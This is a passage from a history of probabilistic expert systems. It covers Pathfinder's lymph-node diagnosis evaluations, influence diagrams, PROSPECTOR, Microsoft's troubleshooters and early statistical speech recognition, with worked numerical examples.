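1. The simple Bayes model is the one that Pathfinder was already using.
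2. The odds-likelihood method is close to MYCIN's certainty factors as Heckerman had reinterpreted them. It compares each disease with all the others together, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method, based on belief functions, works out the probability that each finding alone would give a disease. It then combines these as MYCIN combined rules that support the same conclusion.

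The test used 26 patients, each with a different diagnosis, whom other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and listed the findings. Nathwani saw only the list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He then rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10, seeing the three sets in random order. Heckerman dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the lists confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

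Heckerman also put a price on each wrong diagnosis, because a rating does not show whether a mistake would matter to the patient. If a doctor mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. But if the doctor mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the chance of a cure falls from 90% to less than 20% by the time major symptoms appear.

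Nathwani imagined himself as the patient. For serious errors, he said what probability of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor ones, he said what he would pay to avoid them, such as $100 for the unnecessary antibiotics. About halfway through, he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" To put both on one scale, the group asked what he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers came to about $10 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the antibiotics were equivalent to 10 micromorts. The conversion works only for small risks, because someone who would accept $1,000 to run a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $10 million.

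The table shows the results for the 24 remaining cases. Heckerman weighted the ratings and losses by how common each disease is. The loss is the average extra cost to the patient compared with the best diagnosis under Nathwani's own probabilities.

| Method | Average rating | Cases with the best diagnosis | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
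| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Using the third method instead of the first was therefore like adding a 1% risk of death. The third method repeated INTERNIST-1's mistake of counting the prior again with every finding. It also ignored evidence against a disease. If two findings would each give a disease a probability of 30% and a third rules it out, the method still gives it 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 51%. Heckerman described the method as a warning of what novices could produce from a conflicting literature, so its failure is weak evidence against belief functions when more experienced people use them.

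A subtler fault of the odds-likelihood method is that it can rate two diseases almost equally likely when the findings strongly favour one. Suppose a patient might have any of three equally likely diseases and has twenty findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. The simple Bayes model gives the first disease a probability of 99.7%, while the odds-likelihood method gives the first two 51% and 49%. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the others. Each finding occurs in 60% of patients with the second disease and an average of 50% of patients with the other two, so it counts in favour of the second disease as well as the first. With enough findings, the probabilities of both diseases come close to 100% before the method rescales them to add up to 100%.

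This fault made no patient worse off, since the two methods had the same loss. The difference in their ratings was also somewhat uncertain, because chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. Heckerman had calculated the likelihood ratios from Nathwani's other numbers, and an expert who could estimate them directly might have done better.

The simple Bayes model did well even though its main assumption, that features are independent given the disease, was false. For example, in certain diseases a node with abundant follicles is much more likely to have damaged sinuses (the channels between them). But the group had already merged the most obviously dependent features. It had combined the size and distribution of necrosis (dead tissue) into one feature with four values, so the model never treated them as separate evidence.

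The trainee also entered every notable finding, which usually left little doubt about the answer. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook. When the evidence leaves little doubt, counting some of it twice makes the model too confident but usually doesn't change the diagnosis. Double counting did affect the ratings in some of the five cases where Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood method. Heckerman thought that this method's tendency to blur the differences between diseases had partly made up for the double counting.

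The experiment shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal in a real system. But it measured agreement with the expert who had supplied the probabilities, not with the patients' true diagnoses.

### Getting the numbers from one expert

Heckerman wanted to replace the simple Bayes model with a Bayesian network that included the important dependencies. The simple model already needed almost ten thousand probabilities, as he recalls it, or 16,620 in the version they built, according to his book. A network would need several times as many. Nathwani also had to say which features depended on which. He and Heckerman first tried to draw the network in 1986 and failed.

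Heckerman would ask Nathwani whether, if the disease were known, seeing one feature would change his belief about another. Sometimes Nathwani replied that he had never thought about the two features together, because each helped to distinguish a different group of diseases, and he never confused the two groups. He knew a great deal about how to tell similar diseases apart, but that work hadn't required him to learn much about how such features were related.

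Heckerman developed the similarity network, in which the expert compares only pairs of similar diseases. His book illustrates it with five causes of a sore throat: viral infection, strep throat, mononucleosis (glandular fever), tonsillar cellulitis (an infection of the tonsils) and an abscess beside the tonsil.

1. The expert draws a line between diseases that are easy to confuse, such as strep throat and viral infection, or cellulitis and an abscess. The lines must connect all the diseases, directly or through others. Here four lines are enough.
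2. For each line, the expert imagines that the patient must have one of the two diseases, and draws a small Bayesian network of the findings that help to tell them apart. For strep throat and viral infection, it includes pus on the tonsils, which depends on whether the disease affects one tonsil, both or neither.
3. A program combines the small networks into one, keeping every variable and arrow that appears in any of them.

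In *Dependence and Relevance*, which went online in 2016, Dan Geiger and Heckerman explain that Heckerman actually asked whether each feature in the lymph-node system could ever help to distinguish the diseases in question. If not, Nathwani left it out of that small network.

The combined network can be used to compare an abscess with a viral infection, even though the expert never has to compare them. If two findings are independent in the small network for strep throat and viral infection, they are independent given either disease. Every disease is on at least one line, so if the findings are independent in every small network, they are independent given any of the five. Heckerman proved that the combined network follows from the small ones, provided that no finding rules out a disease. Lymph-node diagnosis did not meet this condition, because some findings do rule out diseases.

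His second technique, partitions, reduced the number of probabilities the expert had to give. For each finding, the expert groups together the diseases that the finding does not help to tell apart, then gives one set of probabilities for each group. Spots on the palate are more likely in strep throat and cellulitis than in the other three diseases, so the expert gives two probabilities instead of five. Suppose these are 30% and 2%, and all five diseases are equally likely beforehand. If the patient has spots, strep throat and cellulitis each rise from 20% to 45%, and the others each fall to 3%. The odds between strep throat and cellulitis do not change, because the expert put them in the same group.

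When a finding depends on other findings, the expert makes a partition for each combination of their values. For example, whether a patient looks seriously ill depends on fever and abdominal pain as well as the disease. Heckerman works through three combinations, in which ten sets of probabilities replace fifteen. The reduction is larger with more diseases. For one feature of lymph nodes, Nathwani sorted more than 60 diseases into five groups.

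Partitions also answered one of the arguments for belief functions. In 1985 Shortliffe and Jean Gordon had argued that probability could not represent evidence that bears on a set of diseases without distinguishing among them, but a partition represents such evidence with ordinary probabilities.

The finished network needed 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani supplied 13,736 of them, fewer than the simple model had needed, and the partitions determined the rest. Nathwani's assessments took 39 hours, about the same time as for the simple model, or roughly ten seconds each. Drawing the network took another 35 hours.

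Both techniques, as Heckerman used them for Pathfinder, assume that the patient has exactly one of the diseases. That assumption is reasonable for lymph nodes, but Pathfinder's success did not show that the same approach would work for QMR-DT's patients. Heckerman described an extension to patients with several diseases but did not test it in Pathfinder.

### Testing whether the network was worth the effort

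*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the network with the simple Bayes version on 53 referred cases. A pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered what she saw under the microscope. Nathwani again rated the two sets of probabilities without knowing which version had produced them.

The evaluation also measured the expected loss from each version's mistakes. To take an example with invented losses, suppose that missing Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 300,000 micromorts and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 50,000. Suppose also that, from the list of findings, Nathwani gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 10% and mononucleosis 90%. Diagnosing mononucleosis has an expected loss of 0.1 × 300,000 = 30,000 micromorts, and diagnosing Hodgkin's disease has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000,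 so mononucleosis is the better diagnosis.

If the program gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 20%, its figures are 60,000 micromorts for diagnosing mononucleosis and 40,000 for diagnosing Hodgkin's disease, so it chooses Hodgkin's disease. By Nathwani's probabilities, that choice is worse by 15,000 micromorts, which is the program's loss. If it gives Hodgkin's disease 12%, it still chooses mononucleosis and its loss is zero. The measure therefore ignores errors in probability that don't change the diagnosis.

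| | Simple Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the best diagnosis, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

Nathwani now valued a micromort at $20, so the network was worth about $6,000 more per patient. It had taken about 40 more hours to build. At a combined rate of $400 an hour for the two authors, the extra work would pay for itself after three patients. At the earlier study's $10 per micromort, it would take five.

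The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (0.7% probability), but the difference in losses is less certain (8%). The simple version's entire loss came from six patients, so the $6,000 figure could be very different with another 53 cases.

Heckerman and Nathwani also looked for what caused the larger differences. Nathwani rated the network more than 1.5 points higher than the simple version in twelve cases, and more than 1.5 points lower in three. The dependencies helped in eight of the twelve, but the pathologist had entered features that depended on one another in only three of those. In the other five, the network had helped Nathwani give better numbers. For example, the colour of the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) in large lymphoid cells depends on the type of cell. He had to average over the types in his head for the simple version, whereas the program did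 the averaging for the network once he had given a figure for each type.

Some of the improvement was unrelated to the form of the model. Nathwani had learned more about one feature since building the simple version, which helped the network in two cases. In another case, the network did better because it divided a disease into two subtypes. One subtype always shows necrosis and sometimes has many plasma cells (a type of white blood cell), while the other never has many plasma cells and may show no necrosis. Finding many plasma cells and no necrosis in a node therefore rules out both subtypes, but a program that treats them as one disease with independent features still assigns the disease some probability. However, the group had spent much more effort testing and refining the simple version, which gave that version an advantage.

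The authors considered the network's small loss "strong evidence" that it was at least as accurate as Nathwani, but this claims too much. They had defined his judgement as correct, so his loss had to be zero, and a test on 53 cases could easily have missed a moderate difference. The test also did not compare him with other specialists.

The researchers did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because pathologists who do not specialise in lymph nodes overlook some features and misidentify others. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis, these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. So the network reasoned better from a given list of findings, but a general pathologist might not benefit much without help in recognising the right features.

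### Intellipath

Nathwani, Horvitz and Heckerman founded a company, Intellipath, and turned Pathfinder into a commercial product for personal computers, also called Intellipath. It included a videodisc with pictures of typical and unusual examples of each feature to help pathologists recognise them. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in North America in 1988. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, and the company had built versions for other tissues, including breast, skin, bone and stomach. The group had only recently added the network to the lymph-node product, so the early copies sold were probably the simple Bayes version.

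Sales showed that pathologists would use a probabilistic expert system, but not that it improved their diagnoses. In 1992 the group was still planning clinical trials. A later grant summary on Grantome describes plans for a randomised trial to measure how much the system helped general pathologists recognise features and combine the evidence.

Without waiting for a trial, Shortliffe wrote in 1991 that Heckerman's work "has convinced me" that there were practical ways to use formal probability in expert systems. He had nominated Heckerman's dissertation for the Association for Computing Machinery's annual award, and it was one of two winners for 1990. He also reported that others had used partitions to build systems for repairing jet engines and for finding faults in gas turbines that generate electricity. By then Heckerman and Horvitz had started a second company, Knowledge Industries, with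 Jack Breese to build expert systems for any kind of diagnosis. This work later led all three to Microsoft.

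## Influence diagrams and Microsoft's troubleshooters

Pathfinder calculated the probability of each disease and left the choice of treatment to the doctors. A program that recommends an action also needs to represent the available actions and the value of each outcome. Decision analysts, who advise businesses, governments and hospitals on difficult choices, had a notation for this called the influence diagram. According to Heckerman, it grew out of an expert system that helped geologists look for ore.

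### PROSPECTOR's conflicting numbers

That system was PROSPECTOR, and Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) described its inference method in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*. They wanted to keep some of the rigour of Bayes' rule while relying on experts' judgement, because adequate statistics seldom existed. Each proposition had a prior probability, and each rule had two likelihood ratios. The odds of the conclusion were multiplied by one ratio if the evidence was present and by the other if it was absent.

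Suppose a geologist gives an ore deposit a prior probability of 10%. Chemically altered rock multiplies the odds by 9, and its absence halves them. Finding altered rock raises the probability of a deposit to 50%, and finding none lowers it to about 5.3%. The geologist also says that 30% of such sites have altered rock. If nobody has examined the rock, the probability of a deposit should still be 10%. But averaging the two cases gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5.3% = 18.7%, so the program would almost double the probability without any new evidence.

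The conflict arises because the geologist has supplied four numbers when any three determine the fourth. With a prior of 10% and those two ratios, altered rock must occur at 10.6% of sites. Experts could also contradict themselves without giving any priors. A geologist might say that altered rock is encouraging but that its absence means nothing. This is inconsistent with probability theory, because if finding the rock would raise the probability, failing to find it must lower it.

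Duda and colleagues accepted that experts' statements would usually conflict, and modified the calculation to allow for this. Their program kept all four numbers and interpolated between them with straight lines. In the example, the deposit's probability is 5.3% if altered rock is certainly absent, 10% if the probability of altered rock is still 30%, and 50% if it is certainly present. A geologist who is 65% sure of having seen altered rock would raise the deposit's probability to 30%, where the ordinary average gives 34%. This method leaves the deposit's probability unchanged when there is no new evidence, but the results no longer follow from any joint distribution.

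A Bayesian network avoids the conflict because the geologist never has to say how often altered rock occurs overall. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz call this a simple solution to a problem that PROSPECTOR left unsolved.

Heckerman gives PROSPECTOR a larger role in the history. By his account, Ronald Howard, later Heckerman's PhD adviser, and James Matheson saw its network at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Hart worked, and it inspired them to create influence diagrams. Pearl then heard Howard give a talk about the diagrams and began his own work on networks.

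The account in Heckerman's talk relies on his recollection and is plausible but imprecise in places. He dates PROSPECTOR's method to 1978 and says Hart moved to SRI afterwards, although the paper describing the method appeared in June 1976. Nilsson, who co-wrote that paper, later gave a different origin for Pearl's work, the puzzle of how people reason so quickly from uncertain information. Pearl took the idea of passing messages between variables from Rumelhart's model of reading. Both accounts could be true if Pearl got the idea of the diagram partly from Howard and the method of calculation from Rumelhart.

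### Choices and values in one diagram

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two additional kinds of node. Rectangles represent decisions, and a diamond represents the value of the outcome. Ovals represent uncertain variables, and a double oval marks a quantity that its parents determine exactly, such as a total cost. An arrow into an uncertain variable means the same as in a Bayesian network. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when choosing.

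Henrion and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has chest pain and may need heart surgery. The diagram has two decisions, whether to image the arteries and whether to operate. Arrows run to the surgery decision from the chest pain and from the imaging result, because the doctor will know both by then. The disease has no arrow to the surgery decision because nobody can observe it directly. The value depends on how long the patient lives, the quality of that life, and the cost.

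Heckerman's example is smaller. A host has to decide whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors:

weather → value ← location

The best outcome, a sunny party outdoors, has a utility of 1, and the worst, a rainy party outdoors, has a utility of 0. An indoor party has a utility of 0.8 in any weather. If the chance of sun is 70%, the outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.7, so the host should hold the party indoors.

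The 0.8 means that the host would be equally happy with an indoor party for sure or with a gamble that gives an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. This also explains why averaging utilities is reasonable. The host can replace the indoor party with the equivalent gamble, and the choice is then between a 70% and an 80% chance of the best outcome. Any decision can be reduced to a comparison of this kind if one can swap each outcome for an equally good gamble and merge several gambles into one.

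John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the original argument in the 1940s, and Heckerman follows Howard's version. Howard named the assumption about merging gambles "no fun in gambling". Someone who enjoys or dreads suspense can reject this assumption. Heckerman acknowledges that people often break these rules, but he presents them as rules that a decision maker should follow.

### The value of a forecast

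Now suppose the host can check a weather forecast before choosing, and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. This adds two arrows:

weather → forecast → location

In the 1970s, analysts solved such problems by drawing a decision tree, with a branch for every choice and every possible event. A tree for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 endpoints, and Henrion reports that decision analysts' influence diagrams typically had fewer than eight variables. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) showed how a program could solve the diagram itself, by removing one node at a time until only the value remains:

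1. Weather points to the forecast, but the host will see the forecast and not the weather. The program reverses this arrow with Bayes' rule. The forecast promises sun with a probability of 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The chance of sun is then 95.5% after a good forecast and 20.6% after a bad one.
2. Weather now points only to the value, so the program averages over it. An outdoor party is worth 0.955 after a good forecast and 0.206 after a bad one, and an indoor party is worth 0.8 after either.
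3. The host knows the forecast when choosing, so the program keeps the better location for each forecast. This is outdoors after a good one and indoors after a bad one.
4. The program averages over the forecast: 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.902.

Without the forecast the host could get 0.8, so the forecast is worth 0.102. If the program had chosen the location before averaging over the weather, it would instead have solved the problem for a host who already knew the weather. That host would get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The difference from 0.8, which is 0.14, is the value of perfect information, and no forecast can be worth more.

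A less accurate forecast may be worth nothing. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance of sun after a forecast of sun is 78%. That is still below the 80% needed to justify going outdoors, so the host stays indoors either way. The forecast changes the host's beliefs, but information has value only if it might change a decision. Gorry and Barnett's programs from the 1960s used the same principle to choose medical tests.

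Reversing arrows can also be used for ordinary questions about probability, so Shachter's method worked on Bayesian networks with loops two years before Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published theirs. Like other exact methods, it can produce very large tables in a network with many loops, because reversing an arrow gives each of the two variables the other's parents.

### Beliefs and values in MYCIN

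In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Horvitz, Breese and Henrion argued that AI and decision analysis had common roots and should be reunited. Three years later, in a version for a wider AI audience, they objected that rule-based systems left out people's preferences or represented them only implicitly.

MYCIN is the best example, and its designers had noticed the problem themselves. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe report the criticism that considerations of utility were "buried" in the certainty factors. They agree that most of the factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. Besides giving extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, MYCIN had rules that referred to their own conclusions. If there was already even weak evidence of *Pseudomonas* and the patient had a particular kind of skin lesion, one such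 rule raised the certainty factor for *Pseudomonas*. The designers often used these rules to bring dangerous organisms back into consideration.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to treat a *Pseudomonas* infection does 100 units of harm, and that the side effects of the right drug do 2. If the drug always works, the doctor should give it whenever the probability of infection is above 2%. If the only available drug does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10%. A patient with a 5% chance of infection should get the first drug but not the second. In an influence diagram, a specialist could account for the new drug by changing one number in the table of values. In MYCIN, the specialist would have to find every rule that someone had strengthened because *Pseudomonas* is dangerous, and guess how much to weaken it. A doctor who saw a high certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* also couldn't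 tell whether the organism was likely or merely dangerous.

This caused few problems for MYCIN as long as it only chose drugs and the drugs stayed much the same. It would matter more in a program that used the same knowledge to answer several kinds of question.

### Two programs for sick apple trees

At the second UAI meeting, in 1986, Henrion argued with another young professor, who believed that rules were a more natural way to record expertise because people do not reason with numerical probabilities. The professor proposed a contest in which each of them would build a program for the same task. *What to do when your model results are ridiculous*, an article on the website of Henrion's software company, Lumina, describes the contest. Henrion spent a week at the professor's university that summer, and they took turns interviewing Daniel Cooley, a plant pathologist who had advised apple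 growers for ten years.

The task was to diagnose root disorders in apple trees and recommend a treatment. Cold winters, waterlogged soil and a fungus-like organism called *Phytophthora* can all damage the roots, and a fungicide can control moderate infections. The professor wrote rules such as "if the *Phytophthora* test is positive, then infection is strongly supported". Henrion's influence diagram recorded the same knowledge from infection to test result, as a 90% chance of a positive test in an infected tree and a 5% chance in a healthy one. It also had nodes for the cost of treatment, the cost of a new tree and the income from a healthy one, which the rules did not cover.

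*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* describes how Henrion built the diagram, which had about 30 variables. Cooley and Henrion took about a day to draw the first version. They started with the decision about the fungicide and included only what seemed likely to affect it. For each probability, Cooley chose a phrase, such as "a toss-up" or "unlikely", then turned it into a number, usually from a list of 13 values.

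Finding a faulty independence assumption sometimes led to a better diagram. Cooley first said that records of cold weather affected both cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region. He then realised that the two were still related even given the weather records. The diagram lacked a variable for whether the region had actually suffered cold damage, which nobody could observe directly. Once Henrion added it, the independence assumptions held.

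Standard patterns like the noisy-OR would have saved work. The table for visible tissue damage, which has three possible causes and four levels of severity, needed 54 numbers. An extended noisy-OR needed 10 and gave very similar probabilities.

*An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems and for Decision Analysis* (Henrion and Cooley, 1987) found that the influence diagram was somewhat larger than the rule-based program and took somewhat more effort to build, but could handle a wider range of cases and questions. The biggest difference was in testing. When Cooley disagreed with the rules' answer, the professor changed the rules until they agreed with him. When Cooley disagreed with the diagram's answer, Henrion checked each number with him, and if Cooley stood by the numbers, Henrion explained how the answer followed from them.

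The main disagreement was about the fungicide, which Cooley recommended for infected trees and the diagram often did not. A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 30% of ailing trees are infected, and only one infected tree in five is still healthy enough to save. If a tree tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 90 / 5 = 18, so the probability of infection rises to 89% and the fungicide has an 18% chance of helping. If saving a tree is worth $100, the expected benefit is $18. The fungicide costs $25, so the grower should replace the tree. Even if the infection were certain, the benefit would be only $20, so more evidence of infection could never make the treatment worthwhile, although it would strengthen the recommendation from the rule "if infected, then treat".

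The explanation changed Cooley's mind about the treatment. Accounts differ on how large the correction was. The 1991 article says the fungicide was barely worthwhile in one particular case. Lumina's article, written more than thirty years after the contest, says the diagram recommended replacing the tree in many cases where infection was strongly suspected.

The comparison involved only one expert and eight test cases, Henrion had built one of the two programs, and nobody followed the trees to see which advice was better. It does show that a program built from an expert's own judgements can give different advice from the expert and be more consistent. A program tuned to reproduce the expert's recommendations could not have revealed the mistake.

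The apple network also helped to show when rough probabilities are good enough. When a program reasons from causes to effects, an error in the probability of a cause always produces a smaller error in the probability of the effect, unless the link between them is certain. Reasoning back from effects to causes can magnify an error. In one case, the weather history made cold damage in the region 95% probable, but there were no reports of it. Cooley had estimated that the chance of no reports was 2.5% if there was damage and 95% if there was none. The probability of damage fell to 33%. If he had estimated 10% instead of 2.5%, it would have fallen only to 67%. Henrion pointed out that this sensitivity arises when two strong pieces of evidence conflict.

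Starting from the decision kept the diagram small, but this approach works less well for general expert systems. Henrion and colleagues noted that almost any finding might matter to some decision in internal medicine, so a designer can rule out little in advance.

### Probability divided by cost

By the time of the contest, Heckerman, Horvitz and Breese were turning these ideas into a business. Heckerman recalls that Horvitz suggested starting their company, Knowledge Industries, in 1986, while the two were cycling between classes at Stanford. One of its networks diagnosed faults in the gas turbine that supplies auxiliary power on a commercial aircraft.

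While finishing his studies, Heckerman got a job as an assistant professor at UCLA. Two weeks after he finished, Nathan Myhrvold, a friend from high school who had become a vice-president of Microsoft, invited him to dinner. Myhrvold had read Heckerman's dissertation and wanted him to apply it to Microsoft's problems. Heckerman refused, but told Myhrvold that he could buy Knowledge Industries. Microsoft bought the company several months later, mainly to hire its three founders.

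Software companies can use diagnosis because customers constantly ask for help with things that do not work. A troubleshooter has to plan repairs as well as find the most probable fault, since each attempted repair takes time. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995), by Heckerman, Breese and Koos Rommelse, described a method that used a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of each fault and then planned the repairs. Its examples included printing problems and cars that would not start.

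The basic rule is to try repairs in order of probability divided by cost. Suppose a printer has exactly one of three faults, and the user can tell after each repair whether it has worked:

| Repair | Probability that it fixes the printer | Time in minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the driver | 50% | 10 | 0.050 |
| Reset the connection | 40% | 4 | 0.100 |
| Replace the cartridge | 10% | 3 | 0.033 |

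Under the rule, the user resets the connection first, then reinstalls the driver, then replaces the cartridge. The user always spends 4 minutes on the first repair, has a 60% chance of needing the second, which takes 10 minutes, and has a 10% chance of needing the third, which takes 3. The expected time is 4 + 6 + 0.3 = 10.3 minutes. Starting with the most probable fault takes 12.3 minutes on average, and starting with the quickest repair takes 11.6.

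The rule works because swapping any two neighbouring repairs that are in the wrong order shortens the expected time, so the best sequence has no such pairs. For example, resetting the connection before reinstalling the driver gives a 40% chance of avoiding 10 minutes' work, which saves 4 minutes on average, but gives up a 50% chance of avoiding 4 minutes' work, which loses 2.

The program can also ask questions. Suppose a one-minute test shows whether the driver is at fault. Half the time it is, and the repair takes 10 minutes. Otherwise, the probabilities become 80% for the connection and 20% for the cartridge, and the expected time is 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 minutes. The average of the two cases is 7.3 minutes, or 8.3 including the test. Without the test, the expected time is 10.3 minutes, so the program should ask. This is the same calculation as for the weather forecast, with minutes in place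 of utilities. To keep the computation manageable, the method considers only one question at a time and assumes that repairs will follow.

The rule gives the best sequence only if there is a single fault, each repair is certain to fix its own fault, and the cost of a repair does not depend on what the user has already done. The last condition fails, for example, when two repairs both require opening the printer, and the user would do better to make them together.

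The rule was older than Microsoft's version. Kalagnanam and Henrion, in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, had tested it on motorcycle engines that would not run properly. They asked expert mechanics in what order they would test the components, how likely each component was to have failed, and how long it would take to test. With these estimates, the rule found the fault in 14% less time on average than the mechanics' sequences did. The 1991 article by Henrion and colleagues reports an improvement of about 20%.

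The mechanics' sequences could not have beaten the rule when judged by the mechanics' own estimates, because the rule is optimal for whatever estimates it receives. The study therefore measured how far the mechanics' habits departed from their own beliefs. The rule kept its advantage when the researchers introduced substantial errors into the probabilities and times, which makes it more likely that the rule would help with real engines.

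Microsoft built troubleshooters of this kind into Windows, including one for printing problems. Its best-known product connected to this research was the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip in Office 97. In a project called Lumiere, Horvitz and his colleagues had used Bayesian networks to infer what a person was trying to do from their recent actions and the words they typed, and influence diagrams to decide whether offering help was worth the interruption. The Office Assistant kept the probabilistic analysis of typed questions but left out the lasting profile of each user's skills and most of the reasoning about sequences of actions. It decided when to offer help unasked by using simple rules that did not consider whether the help was worth the interruption, and these unrequested offers made the paper clip notorious.

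## Speech recognition and language: probability learned from data

Most of the programs described so far got their probabilities from experts. Speech recognition researchers could estimate theirs from data, because a few thousand recorded sentences contain more evidence about how people pronounce words than any phonetician could provide. Some of these researchers were using probability by the early 1970s, when most AI researchers saw no use for it. They had taken it from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

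### The rule-based programme of the 1970s

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter that discouraged most American companies and universities from working on general speech recognition. Liberman's (2010) obituary *Fred Jelinek* quotes his complaint that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce thought that no machine could take general dictation without a native speaker's knowledge of the language. According to *Divination Engines*, Green's (2026) review of a history by Xiaochang Li, this criticism created an opportunity for AI researchers, who proposed to supply that knowledge.

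DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a five-year speech-understanding programme in 1971. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list its goals in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.

Their own system, built at Carnegie Mellon University, consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. Each had a condition and an action, much like a rule in MYCIN. One program proposed syllables, another proposed words and others assembled phrases, and they all wrote their guesses in a shared memory called the blackboard. If a sound could have been "till" or "tell", or "rings" or "brings", the blackboard could hold all the alternatives, each with a credibility rating. The designers combined the ratings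 with formulas they called ad hoc.

The ratings were not very reliable. The program that proposed words from the sound alone found only about 75% of the words spoken, and ranked them, on average, between fourth and fifth among some twenty rivals. Higher-level knowledge made up for much of this. In the final test, on 23 sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% and got at least one word wrong in 19%.

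HWIM, from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), did use probability. It calibrated each knowledge source with statistics on its past performance, then combined the ratings using Bayes' theorem. The most successful system, Harpy, searched a single network instead of using cooperating experts. Its designers at Carnegie Mellon compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the effects of neighbouring words into 15,000 nodes, and the program looked for the path that best matched the sound. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, gives Harpy's accuracy as 91% of sentences from five speakers.

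### Decoding a noisy message

James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built a speech recognition system called Dragon that used a single kind of probabilistic model for every source of knowledge. In *The DRAGON system*, Baker (1975) wrote that this let Dragon work even when the individual sources made many errors. *An introduction to the application of the theory of probabilistic functions* credits Baker and, independently, a group at IBM with applying these models to speech, and the mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues with the underlying theory.

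Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the IBM group began. IBM feared that computers would become so fast that customers would stop needing better ones, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, arrived for a summer job in 1972 and was soon running the group. He and his colleagues treated the speaker's words as a message that had passed through a noisy channel and come out as sound. The recogniser should choose the words that maximise:

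P(sound given words) × P(words)

This is Bayes' rule without the division by P(sound), which is the same for every candidate. The first factor is the acoustic model and the second is the language model. Suppose the sound is twice as probable if the speaker said "till Bob" as if they said "tell Bob", but "tell Bob" is ten times as common in the language. Then, given the sound, "tell Bob" is five times as probable as "till Bob".

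Baker and IBM both used a hidden Markov model for the acoustic model. Andrei Markov had introduced chains in which each event depends only on the one before, and in 1913 he tested them on the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, as Li recounts in *Read an Excerpt from “Divination Engines”*. In a hidden Markov model of speech, the states of the chain are stages in pronouncing a word. The computer cannot observe these states directly, but it can measure the sound each one produces. IBM's system recorded one of 200 sound symbols every hundredth of a second.

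Here is a much smaller model with invented numbers. It has two states, consonant and vowel, and two sounds, a hiss and a hum.

| Current state | Next state is a consonant | Next state is a vowel | Produces a hiss | Produces a hum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Vowel | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the two states are equally likely at the start, and the computer hears a hum, a hiss and a hum. There are eight possible sequences of states. The Viterbi search, which Andrew Viterbi published in 1967 for decoding messages, finds the most probable sequence without listing them all. At each step it keeps only the most probable path into each state, because a less probable path into that state can never lead to a more probable sequence.

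| Sound | Best path ending in a consonant | Best path ending in a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Hum | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Hiss | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405 |
| Hum | 0.064 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.010 | 0.0405 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.033 |

After the hiss, the most probable path runs through two consonants. The last hum changes this, making a vowel throughout the most probable explanation, with the hiss as noise. One second of speech has 100 steps and about 10³⁰ possible paths through two states, but the search compares only four paths at each step.

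The probability of the three sounds is the sum over all eight paths, 0.069, and the best path accounts for less than half of it. The search can therefore rank a word with one very good path above a word with many fairly good ones, even when the second word is more probable overall. Jelinek's group used the method despite knowing about this flaw.

### Learning the numbers

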